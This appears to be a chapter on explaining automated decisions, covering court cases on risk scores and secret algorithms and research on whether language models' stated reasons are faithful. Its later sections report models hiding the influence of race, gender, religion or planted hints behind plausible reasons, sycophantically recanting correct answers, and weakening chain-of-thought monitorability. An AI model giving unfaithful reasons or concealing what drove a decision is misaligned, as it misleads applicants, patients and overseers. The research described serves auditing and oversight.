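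Winning under *Chenery* may not change the result. The SEC reconsidered its order and reached the same conclusion for new reasons. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the new decision in 1947. The disabled man might likewise win his case and still get 20 hours. But he would at least have a reason he could dispute, for example by showing that he can't dress himself after all.

### A risk score at sentencing

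Wisconsin prosecutors believed Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He said he had only driven it afterwards, and pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and using a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the trial judge received a report on his background with a COMPAS assessment attached. The assessment used three bars, each on a scale from one to ten, to show his risk of reoffending before trial, his general risk of reoffending and his risk of reoffending violently, and all three were high.

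The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record, his behaviour under earlier supervision and the risk scores. The two sentences totalled six years in prison and five years of supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, and his case reached the Wisconsin Supreme Court as *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis (2016)*. Defendants have a due process right to be sentenced on accurate information, which includes a right to see and correct the background report. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treated its method as a trade secret and would not say how it weighed the factors or calculated the scores. Loomis argued that he couldn't check a score without this information. According to *Criminal Law Recent Case (2017)*, a comment in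 the Harvard Law Review, the court did not know the method either.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his claim. Loomis had seen the same assessment as the judge. It listed 21 questions and answers, such as how often the police had arrested him (12 times), and he could have corrected any wrong answers. Northpointe's published guide also explained that the scores depended largely on criminal history. The trial judge had given other reasons for the sentence and said that he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. The court also rejected Loomis's arguments that the score described a group instead of him and that it improperly took his sex into account.

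Checking the answers is much less useful without the weights. If Loomis had been arrested 11 times rather than the 12 recorded, he couldn't have told whether the correction would lower his score by three points or leave it unchanged. He also had no way to argue that COMPAS gave a factor too much weight. By Rudin's count, COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, so he may not have seen everything that affected his scores.

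### What a warning can do

The Wisconsin Supreme Court did limit how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use the score to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone. They may consider it when deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision, but it can't be the deciding factor, and they must give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Any background report with a COMPAS score must also carry four warnings about its accuracy:

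- Northpointe has kept the weighting of factors and the calculation of scores secret.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet tested it on Wisconsin's population.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether it rates too many minority offenders as high-risk.
- Its users must keep checking and adjusting it as the population changes.

Loomis's report already included a warning that the scores were not meant for deciding how harsh a sentence should be or whether to send someone to prison. The prosecutor urged the judge to use them anyway, and the judge cited them when he ruled out probation.

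The new warnings are more detailed, but they don't help a judge work out how far to trust a particular score. If she reads that COMPAS may overrate minority offenders, she still can't tell whether a Black defendant's score of eight is too high, or by how much. In the experiments with tissue samples, warnings made people less likely to copy a biased AI, but those people could look at the samples and decide for themselves, while a judge can't check in advance whether a defendant will reoffend.

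The duty to give independent reasons does more for accountability, because an appeal court can examine those reasons. But nearly every sentencing judge can cite the seriousness of the crime and the defendant's record, and no one can test a judge's assurance that the score made no difference. Northpointe never had to defend the score's weights to anyone, so no one is accountable for the score, although the judge remains accountable for the sentence.

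Loomis's sentence stood, and the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear his case in 2017.

### Teachers who could not check their scores

A federal court in Texas took secrecy much more seriously a year later, in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District (2017)*. From 2011 to 2015 the school district rated many of its teachers with software called EVAAS, from the company SAS. The software compared the progress of a teacher's students on standardised tests with the state average. It then calculated

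index = score / standard error

where the standard error measures how uncertain the score is. A teacher whose index fell below −2 got the lowest rating. An expert for the teachers testified that there is no meaningful difference between −2.01 and −1.99, although the two results fall into different categories.

The district defined ineffective teachers by their EVAAS scores and aimed to remove at least 85% of them. In three successive years it removed between 20% and 25%.

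SAS kept its calculations secret from both the district and the teachers, and the district admitted that it never checked the scores. The teachers' expert got far more access than any teacher and still couldn't reproduce the scores. Even when someone found a mistake, the district would not promptly correct it. A new calculation would have cost money and might have changed every other teacher's score, since each score depended on other teachers' students.

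The judge, Stephen Smith, compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over positive drug tests. The laboratory had destroyed their urine samples. A federal appeals court held in 1982 that the controllers needed a chance to test the samples themselves. It found a general description of the laboratory's methods inadequate, even though the controllers could question the laboratory's director. Smith concluded that the teachers needed a way to verify their scores.

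The judge didn't order SAS to reveal its software. If a public body makes important employment decisions with secret algorithms that violate due process, he wrote, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". This remedy addresses a company's objection that disclosure would ruin it, because the company can keep its secret and the public body can buy something else.

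The ruling let only the teachers' procedural claim go to trial. It dismissed the others, including a claim that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational way of judging teachers. Smith held that the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools" that produce only marginal results. The teachers therefore had a plausible right to check that SAS had calculated their scores correctly, but no right to a good measure of teaching, so a district could satisfy the ruling by publishing its formula even if the formula was bad.

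The case ended in a settlement in October 2017. According to a union statement reproduced in *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston* (Ravitch, 2017), the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they can't independently test or challenge. The AFT, the national teachers' union, says the district also agreed to consult teachers about how it appraises them and to pay 237,000 dollars towards legal costs. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016.

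Smith cited *Loomis* and noted that the risk score in that case had not determined the sentence. The Houston district also described its scores as only one factor, but Smith didn't believe it because the district's own targets showed otherwise. A sentencing judge doesn't publish targets, so a defendant can rarely prove how much a score mattered. The Wisconsin court also accepted that a person could challenge a score by disputing it, whereas Smith wanted the person to be able to verify it. Together, the two rulings protect a teacher's job more strongly than a defendant's liberty, although neither court binds the other.

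### A disability budget in Idaho

Unlike the Houston teachers, who never saw the software, people in Idaho who had been harmed by a formula did get to see it, and it turned out to be badly flawed. Medicaid, a public health programme mainly for people on low incomes, pays for care that lets adults with developmental disabilities live at home. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho in *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong*, assessors visited each person and recorded what help he or she needed, and the state used a software tool to convert the answers into a budget.

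In 2011 the state began to cut many of these budgets, and some of the people affected sued. Officials at first refused to reveal the formula because they considered it a trade secret. The Associated Press (2016) reports that they later offered to show it to the 12 residents who were suing if the residents kept it confidential, but the residents refused. According to the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represented the residents, a court then stopped the cuts and made the state publish its formulas for everyone in Idaho, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2015.

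Richard Eppink, the group's lawyer, said in 2017 that they had found the state built its formula from past records but threw out about two-thirds of them because of data-entry errors and figures that made no sense. The state's own tests had shown differences between parts of Idaho that it couldn't explain, and the group's experts found basic statistical flaws in the formula. In March 2016 the court ordered substantial new safeguards, holding that the state's system "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights", according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*.

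A perfectly faithful explanation of one person's budget would not have revealed the missing records. She would have learned, say, that her budget fell because she could now cook, and she might have accepted it. Finding the fault required the formula, the data behind it, and statisticians who could interpret both. It also took years, and the participants could wait that long only because the court had stopped the cuts while the case went on. Loomis also had an expert, but the expert testified after the sentencing.

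Replacing the formula has been harder than exposing it. A settlement required the state to develop a new system by 2020. The state missed that deadline and a later one in 2022, and by 2024 the court had approved a special master, an outside official who helps the two sides carry out a settlement (*Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool*, ACLU of Idaho). In March 2025 the court's *Memorandum Decision and Order (2025)* found the state in civil contempt and ordered it to pay a year of the other side's monitoring costs.

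By then the two sides had also fought over another secret, the user's manual for an assessment called the SIS-A. In 2023, according to the Idaho Business Review's *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (2023), a judge told them to agree on a plan for disclosing the manual in cases where a budget cut raised concerns about an assessor. If they couldn't agree, the state could instead provide independent assessors who had the manual, could help people challenge their results and would testify for them. For someone with a serious intellectual disability, an assessor who will testify is probably more useful than the manual.

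### Evidence from a machine

The Wisconsin Supreme Court never decided whether COMPAS was reliable enough to use as evidence, because the ordinary rules of evidence don't apply at sentencing. At a federal trial, Rule 702 requires an expert witness's methods to be reliable, including any AI she uses. The rule doesn't clearly cover non-expert witnesses. In a summary reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin warns that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

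The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts these rules for the federal courts, proposed a new Rule 707 to close the gap. It would hold AI output to the same standard as an expert's testimony when no expert presents it. The committee rewrote the draft in May 2026 after public comments. Under the new version, the party offering the evidence would have to notify the other side in advance and would normally have to bring an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing tests with a low error rate.

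According to a note to the draft, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find that the method has not been shown to be reliable. But an expert can overcome this by describing how developers trained the system and presenting studies that show few errors. Judges would also consider whether the developers tested the system in similar conditions, whether anyone can reproduce its output, and whether the other side and independent researchers have access to it. Reproducibility and access would have been hard to show for EVAAS.

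The draft rule is a sensible compromise, but no court has to follow it. Some commenters saw no problem to solve yet. The ACLU and the New York City Bar Association replied that AI evidence was already reaching courts without experts, especially in criminal cases. Critics also feared that the rule would encourage such evidence. Law professor Andrea Roth answered that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

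The committee decided not to seek comments on the new draft until it had heard from technical experts. It scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to consider whether the rule was needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if they revive it, the rule could not take effect before 2029 under the timetable in Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). Ontario may move faster, since the province expected the text of its own rules in November, according to Wilbur (2026) in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*.

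### Defendants and the software used against them

Without a national rule, a defendant's access to the software depends largely on the state. In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court considered TrueAllele, a program that estimates whether a suspect's DNA is in a mixture from several people. Prosecutors wanted to use its results against Corey Pickett, who was charged with murder. The court required them to give his experts the program's source code, under an order protecting the developer's secrets, before the trial judge decided whether the program was reliable.

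New York's highest court ruled the other way in 2022. It upheld John Wakefield's murder conviction although he had never seen TrueAllele's code, largely because studies had validated the program and the developer had testified. Validation studies measure how often a program is right in general, but they could miss a programming error that affects only unusual mixtures. Unlike Pickett's experts, Wakefield's could not look for such an error in the code and could only argue that one might exist.

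In 2023 the New Jersey court extended its approach to facial recognition. Police had identified Francisco Arteaga as a robbery suspect after a search of security footage, and the court ordered prosecutors to disclose details such as which program the police had used and how often it made mistakes. Using an error rate costs a defendant much less than having an expert review source code. TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code, and an expert who read ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half working years to read it all. Few defendants can pay for even a month of that work, so a court that grants access also has to consider who will pay and when the trial will start.

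Many defendants never reach this argument because they plead guilty, as Loomis did. They must decide whether to accept a plea bargain before any judge has examined the software, and sometimes before they know the police used any.

### Judges who use language models

Judges have also been questioned about the use of AI in their own chambers. In 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders after lawyers in the cases spotted invented quotations or other serious errors. The judges later told the Senate Judiciary Committee's chairman that an intern had used ChatGPT on one order and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, on the other.

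In July 2025, the federal courts' administrative office issued interim guidance that lets judges and their staff use AI but warns them to check its output and not to delegate core judicial functions, such as deciding a case. The guidance leaves individual courts to write their own policies and to consider whether to disclose their use of AI. *Insights from The Judicial Perspective on AI and Legal Technology* (Pemberton, 2026) reports that three judges at a legal software company's conference also favoured practical limits over complete bans and insisted that a human judge must remain ultimately accountable. Misuse of AI was still among the main topics at a meeting of federal judicial leaders in September 2026, according to Law360's *AI Flubs, More Secure PACER Get Judiciary Forum Spotlight*.

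The lawyers caught these errors because they had the case file, knew the law and could look up a quotation in minutes. They would have had much more trouble with an order whose quotations were all genuine but whose conclusion came from a language model. An appeal court can test whether the written reasons support such an order, but unless the judge discloses it, neither the court nor the losing side is likely to learn that the model produced the result first and the reasons afterwards.

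## Language models that state their own reasons

A judge can ask a language model why it drafted an order as it did, just as she can ask a clerk why he recommended a ruling. Unlike a scorecard or risk score, the model can reply in complete sentences, refer to the facts of the case and answer follow-up questions. But it produces its reasons by the same process as any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that they are the real ones. Because the replies resemble a clerk's, a court, bank or hospital may still be tempted to treat them as testimony about how the model reached its decision.

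### Reasons before and after the answer

A language model can give reasons before or after its answer. The text it writes before the answer is called its chain of thought. A rationale comes after the answer, usually because someone asked. Models solve many hard problems better when they write out steps first, so developers now train "reasoning models" to do this at length.

Suppose a bank gives a model, M, a loan application x. The model writes a chain of thought c, then uses both texts to produce a decision y:

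c = M(x)

y = M(x, c)

The model works from both the application and its chain of thought, so either can affect the decision. The applicant's surname could therefore affect the decision without appearing in the chain of thought. It could also affect the chain of thought, by making the model describe her debts in gloomier terms.

If the bank then asks why, the model writes a rationale based on x, c and y. The decision already exists, so the rationale can't have influenced it. The model may give the real reason, or it may give the reasons that usually accompany refusals in the text it learned from. Developers also train models to write answers that people rate highly, and a false reason can be as convincing as a true one.

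### Planted hints

Researchers usually don't know why a model gave an answer, so they plant a reason and see whether the model mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed models multiple-choice questions with the answers filled in, and the right answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and wrote plausible arguments for A that did not mention the pattern. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which Lanham and colleagues cut models' written reasoning short or added errors to it. The models could still reach the right answer, so they did not always depend on the written reasoning.

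In 2025, Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether reasoning models mention hints that change their answers. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

Reasoning models disclose what influenced their answers more often than older models do. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek R1 described a hint's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. The rate depends heavily on the type of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An auditor who planted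 only harmful hints would wrongly conclude that the model reports nearly everything that influences it.

Models can also give false reasons without a planted bias in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. A model might answer yes when asked whether X is bigger than Y, answer yes again when asked whether Y is bigger than X, and argue plausibly for both answers.

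Some omissions are harmless, because no short text can list everything that influenced a decision, but Chen and colleagues counted only cases in which the hint had changed the answer. An American lender must include every principal reason in a refusal notice, and a fact that turns an approval into a refusal would often be one.

### Hiring decisions that changed with a name

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested models on a more realistic decision, whether to offer a job candidate an interview. They took real résumés of information technology workers and changed the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate. Every prompt included a warning against discrimination.

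The warnings worked with simple prompts. The researchers then added ordinary details about the employer, such as its name, location and culture, or told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these changes, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. The researchers checked the models' justifications with a keyword search and another model, and found none that mentioned race or gender.

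Claude 4 Sonnet, a reasoning model, reversed its decision on 63 résumés when only the signal of race or gender changed, and this influence never appeared in its reasoning. Someone who read only one of these justifications would have had no grounds for suspicion, because the problem is visible only when the two versions are compared.

Asking a model for its reasons can change its decision. When three commercial models had to answer only yes or no about candidates for a job at Meta, race made a difference of 6 to 9 points. The gap disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning first, but returned when the researchers added the instruction about the top 10%. An employer therefore can't assume that a model will decide fairly just because it has to give reasons.

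### Loans and mortgages

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this kind of test and ran it on seven models with 2,500 invented loan applications. A language model suggested factors that might affect the decision, then wrote two versions of each application that differed in one factor. The researchers counted how often the decision changed between versions.

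For example, suppose that adding a sentence to 1,000 applications turns 40 refusals into approvals and 10 approvals into refusals. The approval rate rises by 30 in 1,000, or 3 percentage points. If the sentence had no real effect, the changes would split roughly evenly between the two directions. McNemar's test measures how uneven they are:

(40 − 10)² / (40 + 10) = 18

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 less than 5% of the time, so the sentence almost certainly had an effect. Arcuschin and colleagues set a stricter limit because they were testing many factors. They reported a hidden influence only if the model cited the factor in at most 30% of the responses where the decision changed.

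Five models favoured women by 1.5 to 2.8 points. Three favoured applicants who seemed more proficient in English, and two of those also favoured a formal tone. Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate was 3.7 points higher for applicants from minority religions. In one pair of applications that differed only in religion, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other, and neither response cited religion.

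Even when a model mentions a factor, the mention doesn't show whether the factor affected its decision. Grok 4.1 Fast commented on applicants' backgrounds far more often than the other models, but in loan cases it described them as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Arcuschin and colleagues counted such dismissals as mentions. They show that the model picked up the information, but its claim that the information was irrelevant still needs testing.

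To check their method, the researchers instructed a model to favour certain applicants and hide that it was doing so. The method detected 85% of these biases. It can't find a factor that nobody thinks to propose, though, and altering an application may change more than intended. A new first name, for instance, can suggest age or class as well as ethnicity.

Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, studied the reasons that models gave after a decision. They took real mortgage applications that American lenders had denied, all from neighbourhoods with large minority populations. Each had a second version with the same applicant finances, set in a mostly white neighbourhood with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area. Four small models judged 8,373 such pairs and chose their reasons for denial from nine standard codes.

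Three of the models denied the minority-neighbourhood version more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where one model denied 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the altered ones. The fourth, Mistral-7B, denied the two versions at almost the same rate but gave different reasons, which an audit of denial rates alone would have missed. When it denied both versions of an application from those New York neighbourhoods, it cited "Other" for 51.3% of the originals and 7.7% of the altered ones.

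Some of the reasons had no basis in the file. A model adapted for finance cited credit history in 52.6% of denials for Black neighbourhoods in Georgia and 45.9% for their white counterparts, although the researchers had given it no credit information. The difference between the two rates could only have come from the neighbourhood.

The study probably exaggerates the problem in one respect, because none of the nine codes covered the neighbourhood and "Other" may sometimes have been the most accurate choice. Earnest's employees had the same difficulty with their drop-down menu. The files also lacked credit scores, which may have made the neighbourhood more influential than it would be at a real bank. Larger models might behave differently.

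Agarwal and colleagues also tried telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood. For one model, this cut the average gap in denials from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but it then began to cite credit history more often for the minority version, in 10 of 15 comparisons. A lender has to test both decisions and stated reasons, because the reasons became less reliable even as the decisions became fairer.

### Medical and legal answers

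Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave 100 medical exam questions to the commercial models ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5. When the researchers added a hint pointing to a wrong answer, the models chose that answer 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 points. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two almost never did.

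The hint was blunt ("The correct answer is option B"), and a model trained to follow instructions may have treated it as one. But medical records contain similar hints. If a referral letter says "probably pneumonia" and a model agrees, the doctor needs to know whether the model relied on the X-ray report or repeated the letter's diagnosis.

Afolabi and colleagues also had the models quote the part of the question that supported each step of their reasoning, then blanked out those passages one at a time. Only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer. This is weaker evidence than it looks that the models didn't rely on the passages they quoted. A patient's fever and cough, for example, may both point to the same diagnosis, so the model can still reach it when one of them is deleted.

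Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, changed clinical facts instead of deleting them. In one example, they changed a question about acute mountain sickness to one about the chronic form, but the model's reasoning still discussed the acute form. After 72.9% of such changes, the models neither mentioned the new fact nor changed their answer. However, two clinicians checked a sample and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of cases. A good explanation can leave out a fact that makes no difference, so some of these omissions were reasonable. Reasoning that states the old fact as if it were still true is harder to excuse.

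Xu and colleagues also found that the models were no less accurate when they didn't write out their reasoning, so the written steps apparently contributed little to the answers on these exam questions. A doctor also can't infer from a correct diagnosis that the model's stated reasons are sound. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) warns that accuracy, consistency and consensus are misleading signs of faithfulness in clinical advice.

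Stated reasons can also match a model's behaviour. In *Judge AI* (2026), a GPT model decided a war crimes appeal with either a sympathetic or an unsympathetic defendant. The model often acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as irrelevant. Its decisions showed no significant difference between the two defendants, even when the researchers told it to take sympathy into account. The dismissals therefore seem to have been accurate, but checking this required comparing the two versions.

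### Is written reasoning an explanation?

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that a chain of thought can mislead and is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. The hiring and loan experiments support the claim that it isn't sufficient, since the models' written reasons were coherent and relevant but left out what had changed the decision. They also show why it isn't necessary, since the researchers found the influence of race by comparing decisions, which they could have done even if the models had written nothing.

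Other researchers reply that imperfect evidence is still worth having. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends monitoring chains of thought alongside other safety methods, while accepting that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring them can catch far more misbehaviour than watching a model's actions and outputs alone. If a bank's model writes that it is refusing an applicant because of her surname, the bank has an excellent reason to investigate, but the model's failure to mention her surname is very little evidence that it played no part.

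A model's written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to complete the task. Suppose a bank asks a model to calculate a self-employed applicant's average income from 14 months of irregular payments. The model may write down running totals and use them in later steps, so a wrong total will usually lead to a wrong average. An employee can check the arithmetic line by line. But a model can judge whether a résumé looks impressive without writing anything, and Karvonen and Marks suggest that in such tasks the written reasoning can easily omit what influenced the decision.

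Many real decisions combine both kinds of task. In the pair of loan applications that differed only in religion, the debt-to-income ratio was the same, but the model's judgement of whether it was too high changed. A bank can therefore give more weight to the written calculation than to the reasons for the final judgement.

### Why reasoning text is becoming less informative

Written reasoning may become less useful for monitoring models as they improve, because they need written steps for fewer tasks. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what that reasoning contains. Better initial training improves the first ability, and some later training can improve the second. Both measures are imperfect, but OpenAI concludes from them that more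 intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

The British government's AI Security Institute has seen a similar trend in models it tests before their release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. Both organisations are mainly concerned with catching misbehaviour by AI agents, not with explaining refused loans. But a model that can judge a loan application without written steps can also leave the decisive step out of its written reasoning. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability.

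### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to find out what happens inside a model instead of relying on what it writes. A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called activations. Karvonen and Marks compared the average activations for texts about Black and white people, and used the difference to find a direction in the numbers that corresponded to race. They did the same for gender. They then edited the activations while the model was reading a résumé:

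v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v is the original list of numbers and u is the direction for race, scaled to a length of one. The product v · u measures how far v lies along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages on this measure. If one group averages 1 and the other averages 3, the edit sets every candidate's value to 2 and changes nothing in the directions perpendicular to u.

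In four models with public weights, the edit usually reduced the gap in interview rates to under 1 percentage point, and always to under 2.5. It also worked when the only clue to race was an alumni network at a historically Black college, although the researchers had found the direction using unrelated, invented texts. The edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

Changing the activations (internal numbers) associated with race changed the model's decisions, which is good evidence that those activations had helped cause them. The written justifications had given no sign of this. But the method can only test a reason somebody already suspects, and doesn't list all the reasons for one person's rejection. The altered activations may also carry other information that tends to accompany race. And the method requires access to the activations, which a hospital or bank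 that rents a commercial model over the internet doesn't normally have.

### What a deployer should test and record

A deployer can test a language model's stated reason by altering the case and running it again, as with other models. The deployer has to run each version many times because a language model's output varies. Suppose a model refuses a loan, citing the applicant's short time in her job. If it refuses the original file in 48 of 50 runs but refuses a copy with longer employment in only 6 of 50, the stated reason affected the decision. If it still refuses the altered copy in 47 runs, either the stated reason is false or something else in the file was enough for a refusal.

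The bank should also change facts that the model didn't mention, including the applicant's name, address and writing style. It can run these tests on a large sample before it uses the model on customers, and again on any decision that someone disputes.

None of this is possible later unless the bank keeps the right records. American guidance on bank models excludes generative AI, so a bank there has to set its own rules for such records. They should include at least:

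- the complete input, including the bank's standing instructions to the model and any earlier messages
- the documents that the system retrieved
- the exact version of the model and the settings that control its randomness
- the full output and any changes an employee made to it

Many systems search a collection of texts, such as a bank's lending policies or a hospital's treatment guidelines, and add the relevant passages to the model's input. These passages are easy to overlook. If the bank rewrites its policy in June, retesting a May decision in July may give a different result, even with the same model and applicant file. The bank therefore has to keep the passages themselves, because a link would lead to the new policy.

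Recording the model's version is of little use once the supplier has withdrawn that version, because nobody else can then rerun the applicant's case. A deployer can negotiate continued access, or test important refusals while the version is available.

The bank may not be able to record the model's reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that in May 2026 OpenAI gave customers summaries of the reasoning but not the original text. Anthropic could supply the text or a summary written by a model, but some of its models provided neither by default. A bank that files a summary has a shortened account of reasoning that may itself have left out what decided the case.

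## Where the comparison with human decision-makers holds and where it breaks

Like an AI system's explanation, a loan officer's note in a customer's file is a shortened account of her reasoning and may leave out what decided the case. Banks, hospitals and courts have relied on notes like this for generations. If people often get their own reasons wrong, it may be unfair to demand more accurate explanations from AI.

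Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommended in 2017 that, for the time being, the law should demand explanations of AI decisions wherever it would demand them from a person, and to a similar standard. With a lower standard, organisations could escape scrutiny by handing their decisions to software. A higher one would add costs that small companies might struggle to pay, and could push developers towards systems that are easy to explain but make worse decisions. The group compared the two kinds of decision-maker in a short table, which amounts to this:

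| | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths | Can explain a decision afterwards | Can repeat a decision; feel no social pressure |
| Weaknesses | May explain it inaccurately; feel social pressure | Need engineering in advance, a defined set of concepts and stored data |

These entries suit a credit scorecard better than a language model because a scorecard gives the same file the same score every time. A language model's answer may vary from run to run, and the supplier may withdraw the model.

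The entry about concepts means that designers must prepare a system in advance to explain its decisions in the terms people will want. Suppose a lawyer asks, two years after a refusal, whether a lender's model penalised older applicants. If nobody recorded applicants' ages, the lender can't find out, whereas a doctor can answer an unexpected question about a patient's age. A language model can now answer unexpected questions too, but its answer may be unreliable, leaving out what changed the decision, as happened in the hiring experiments.

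The entry on social pressure has become the least accurate. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, asked AI assistants factual questions and then challenged the answers by writing "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" One assistant, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions. That model is long obsolete, but the tendency persists. Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. One cause is that developers train models on people's ratings, and people tend to like agreement.

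Doshi-Velez and colleagues concluded that AI systems don't need the legal protection that jurors have from explaining their decisions. That still seems right, because a model can't suffer retaliation for a decision as a juror can. But if a supervisor asks a language model whether it refused someone because of her age, it may produce an admission that is no more reliable than the reason it first gave. With AI, the supervisor should instead test the model on copies of the file with the age changed, without telling it what she suspects.

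### How well people explain themselves

The table's remaining entry is that people explain their decisions inaccurately, which psychologists have long studied. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which 52 passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. 12% of people chose the pair on the far left, while 40% chose the one on the far right. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the researchers asked about it directly.

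Newell and Shanks objected in 2014 that these people may have been right about their reasons. Someone who works from left to right and keeps the latest pair if it seems at least as good will often end up with the last one. Position then affects the choice even though the person is comparing quality.

Another 1977 study, by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, is closer to a hiring decision. Students read a job applicant's file, in which the researchers varied facts such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee during her interview. The students rated her and estimated how much each fact had influenced them. Except when they rated her intelligence, their estimates had little to do with the facts' real effects. The estimates closely matched the guesses of other people who had only been asked what would influence someone. The students seem to have given reasons that sounded plausible, which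 is also the main worry about a language model's rationale.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues went further in 2005 by asking people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On three trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at once. Including people who later said they had suspected something raises the figure to no more than about a quarter. One man said he had made his choice because he liked earrings, but the woman he had originally chosen wasn't wearing any.

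Little depended on these choices, and a judge would surely notice if someone changed a two-year sentence to six. The best-known evidence about real judges, which is also the most disputed, suggests that hunger may affect their parole rulings, though no judge would give it as a reason. In 2011 Danziger and colleagues analysed 1,112 rulings, mostly on parole, by eight Israeli judges. The share in the prisoner's favour started at about 65%, fell almost to zero by the end of a session, and returned to about 65% after a meal break.

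Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied that the order of cases wasn't random. The boards tried to finish one prison's cases before a break, and prisoners without lawyers, who usually do worse, tended to come last. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern remained when they accounted for legal representation. In 2016 Glöckner suggested that some of the drop in favourable rulings could come from judges avoiding long cases just before lunch, without their being any harsher, since favourable rulings took about 7.4 minutes and unfavourable ones about 5.2.

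The study is therefore poor evidence that hunger makes judges harsh, at least to the extent first reported. The dispute has lasted partly because nobody can put the same prisoner before the same judge at nine o'clock and again at noon, a test that would take seconds with a model.

### When expecting questions improves a decision

A reason can be useful even if it is an imperfect record of how a decision was made, because people may decide more carefully when they know they will have to give one. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments in 1999 and found that this happens only under certain conditions. People need to know before they form an opinion that they will have to explain it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, care about accuracy, and care more about how people reach a decision than about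 the result.

People who have to justify a decision tend to adopt their audience's views if they know them, and to look for arguments in their own defence if they have already committed themselves. In one of Tetlock's experiments, people who read the evidence in a murder case gave too much weight to whatever came first, unless they knew beforehand that they would have to justify their verdict. Telling them only after they had read the evidence did not prevent the mistake. Tetlock and Boettger found in 1989 that expecting questions can also make judgement worse, by leading people to give more weight to irrelevant details.

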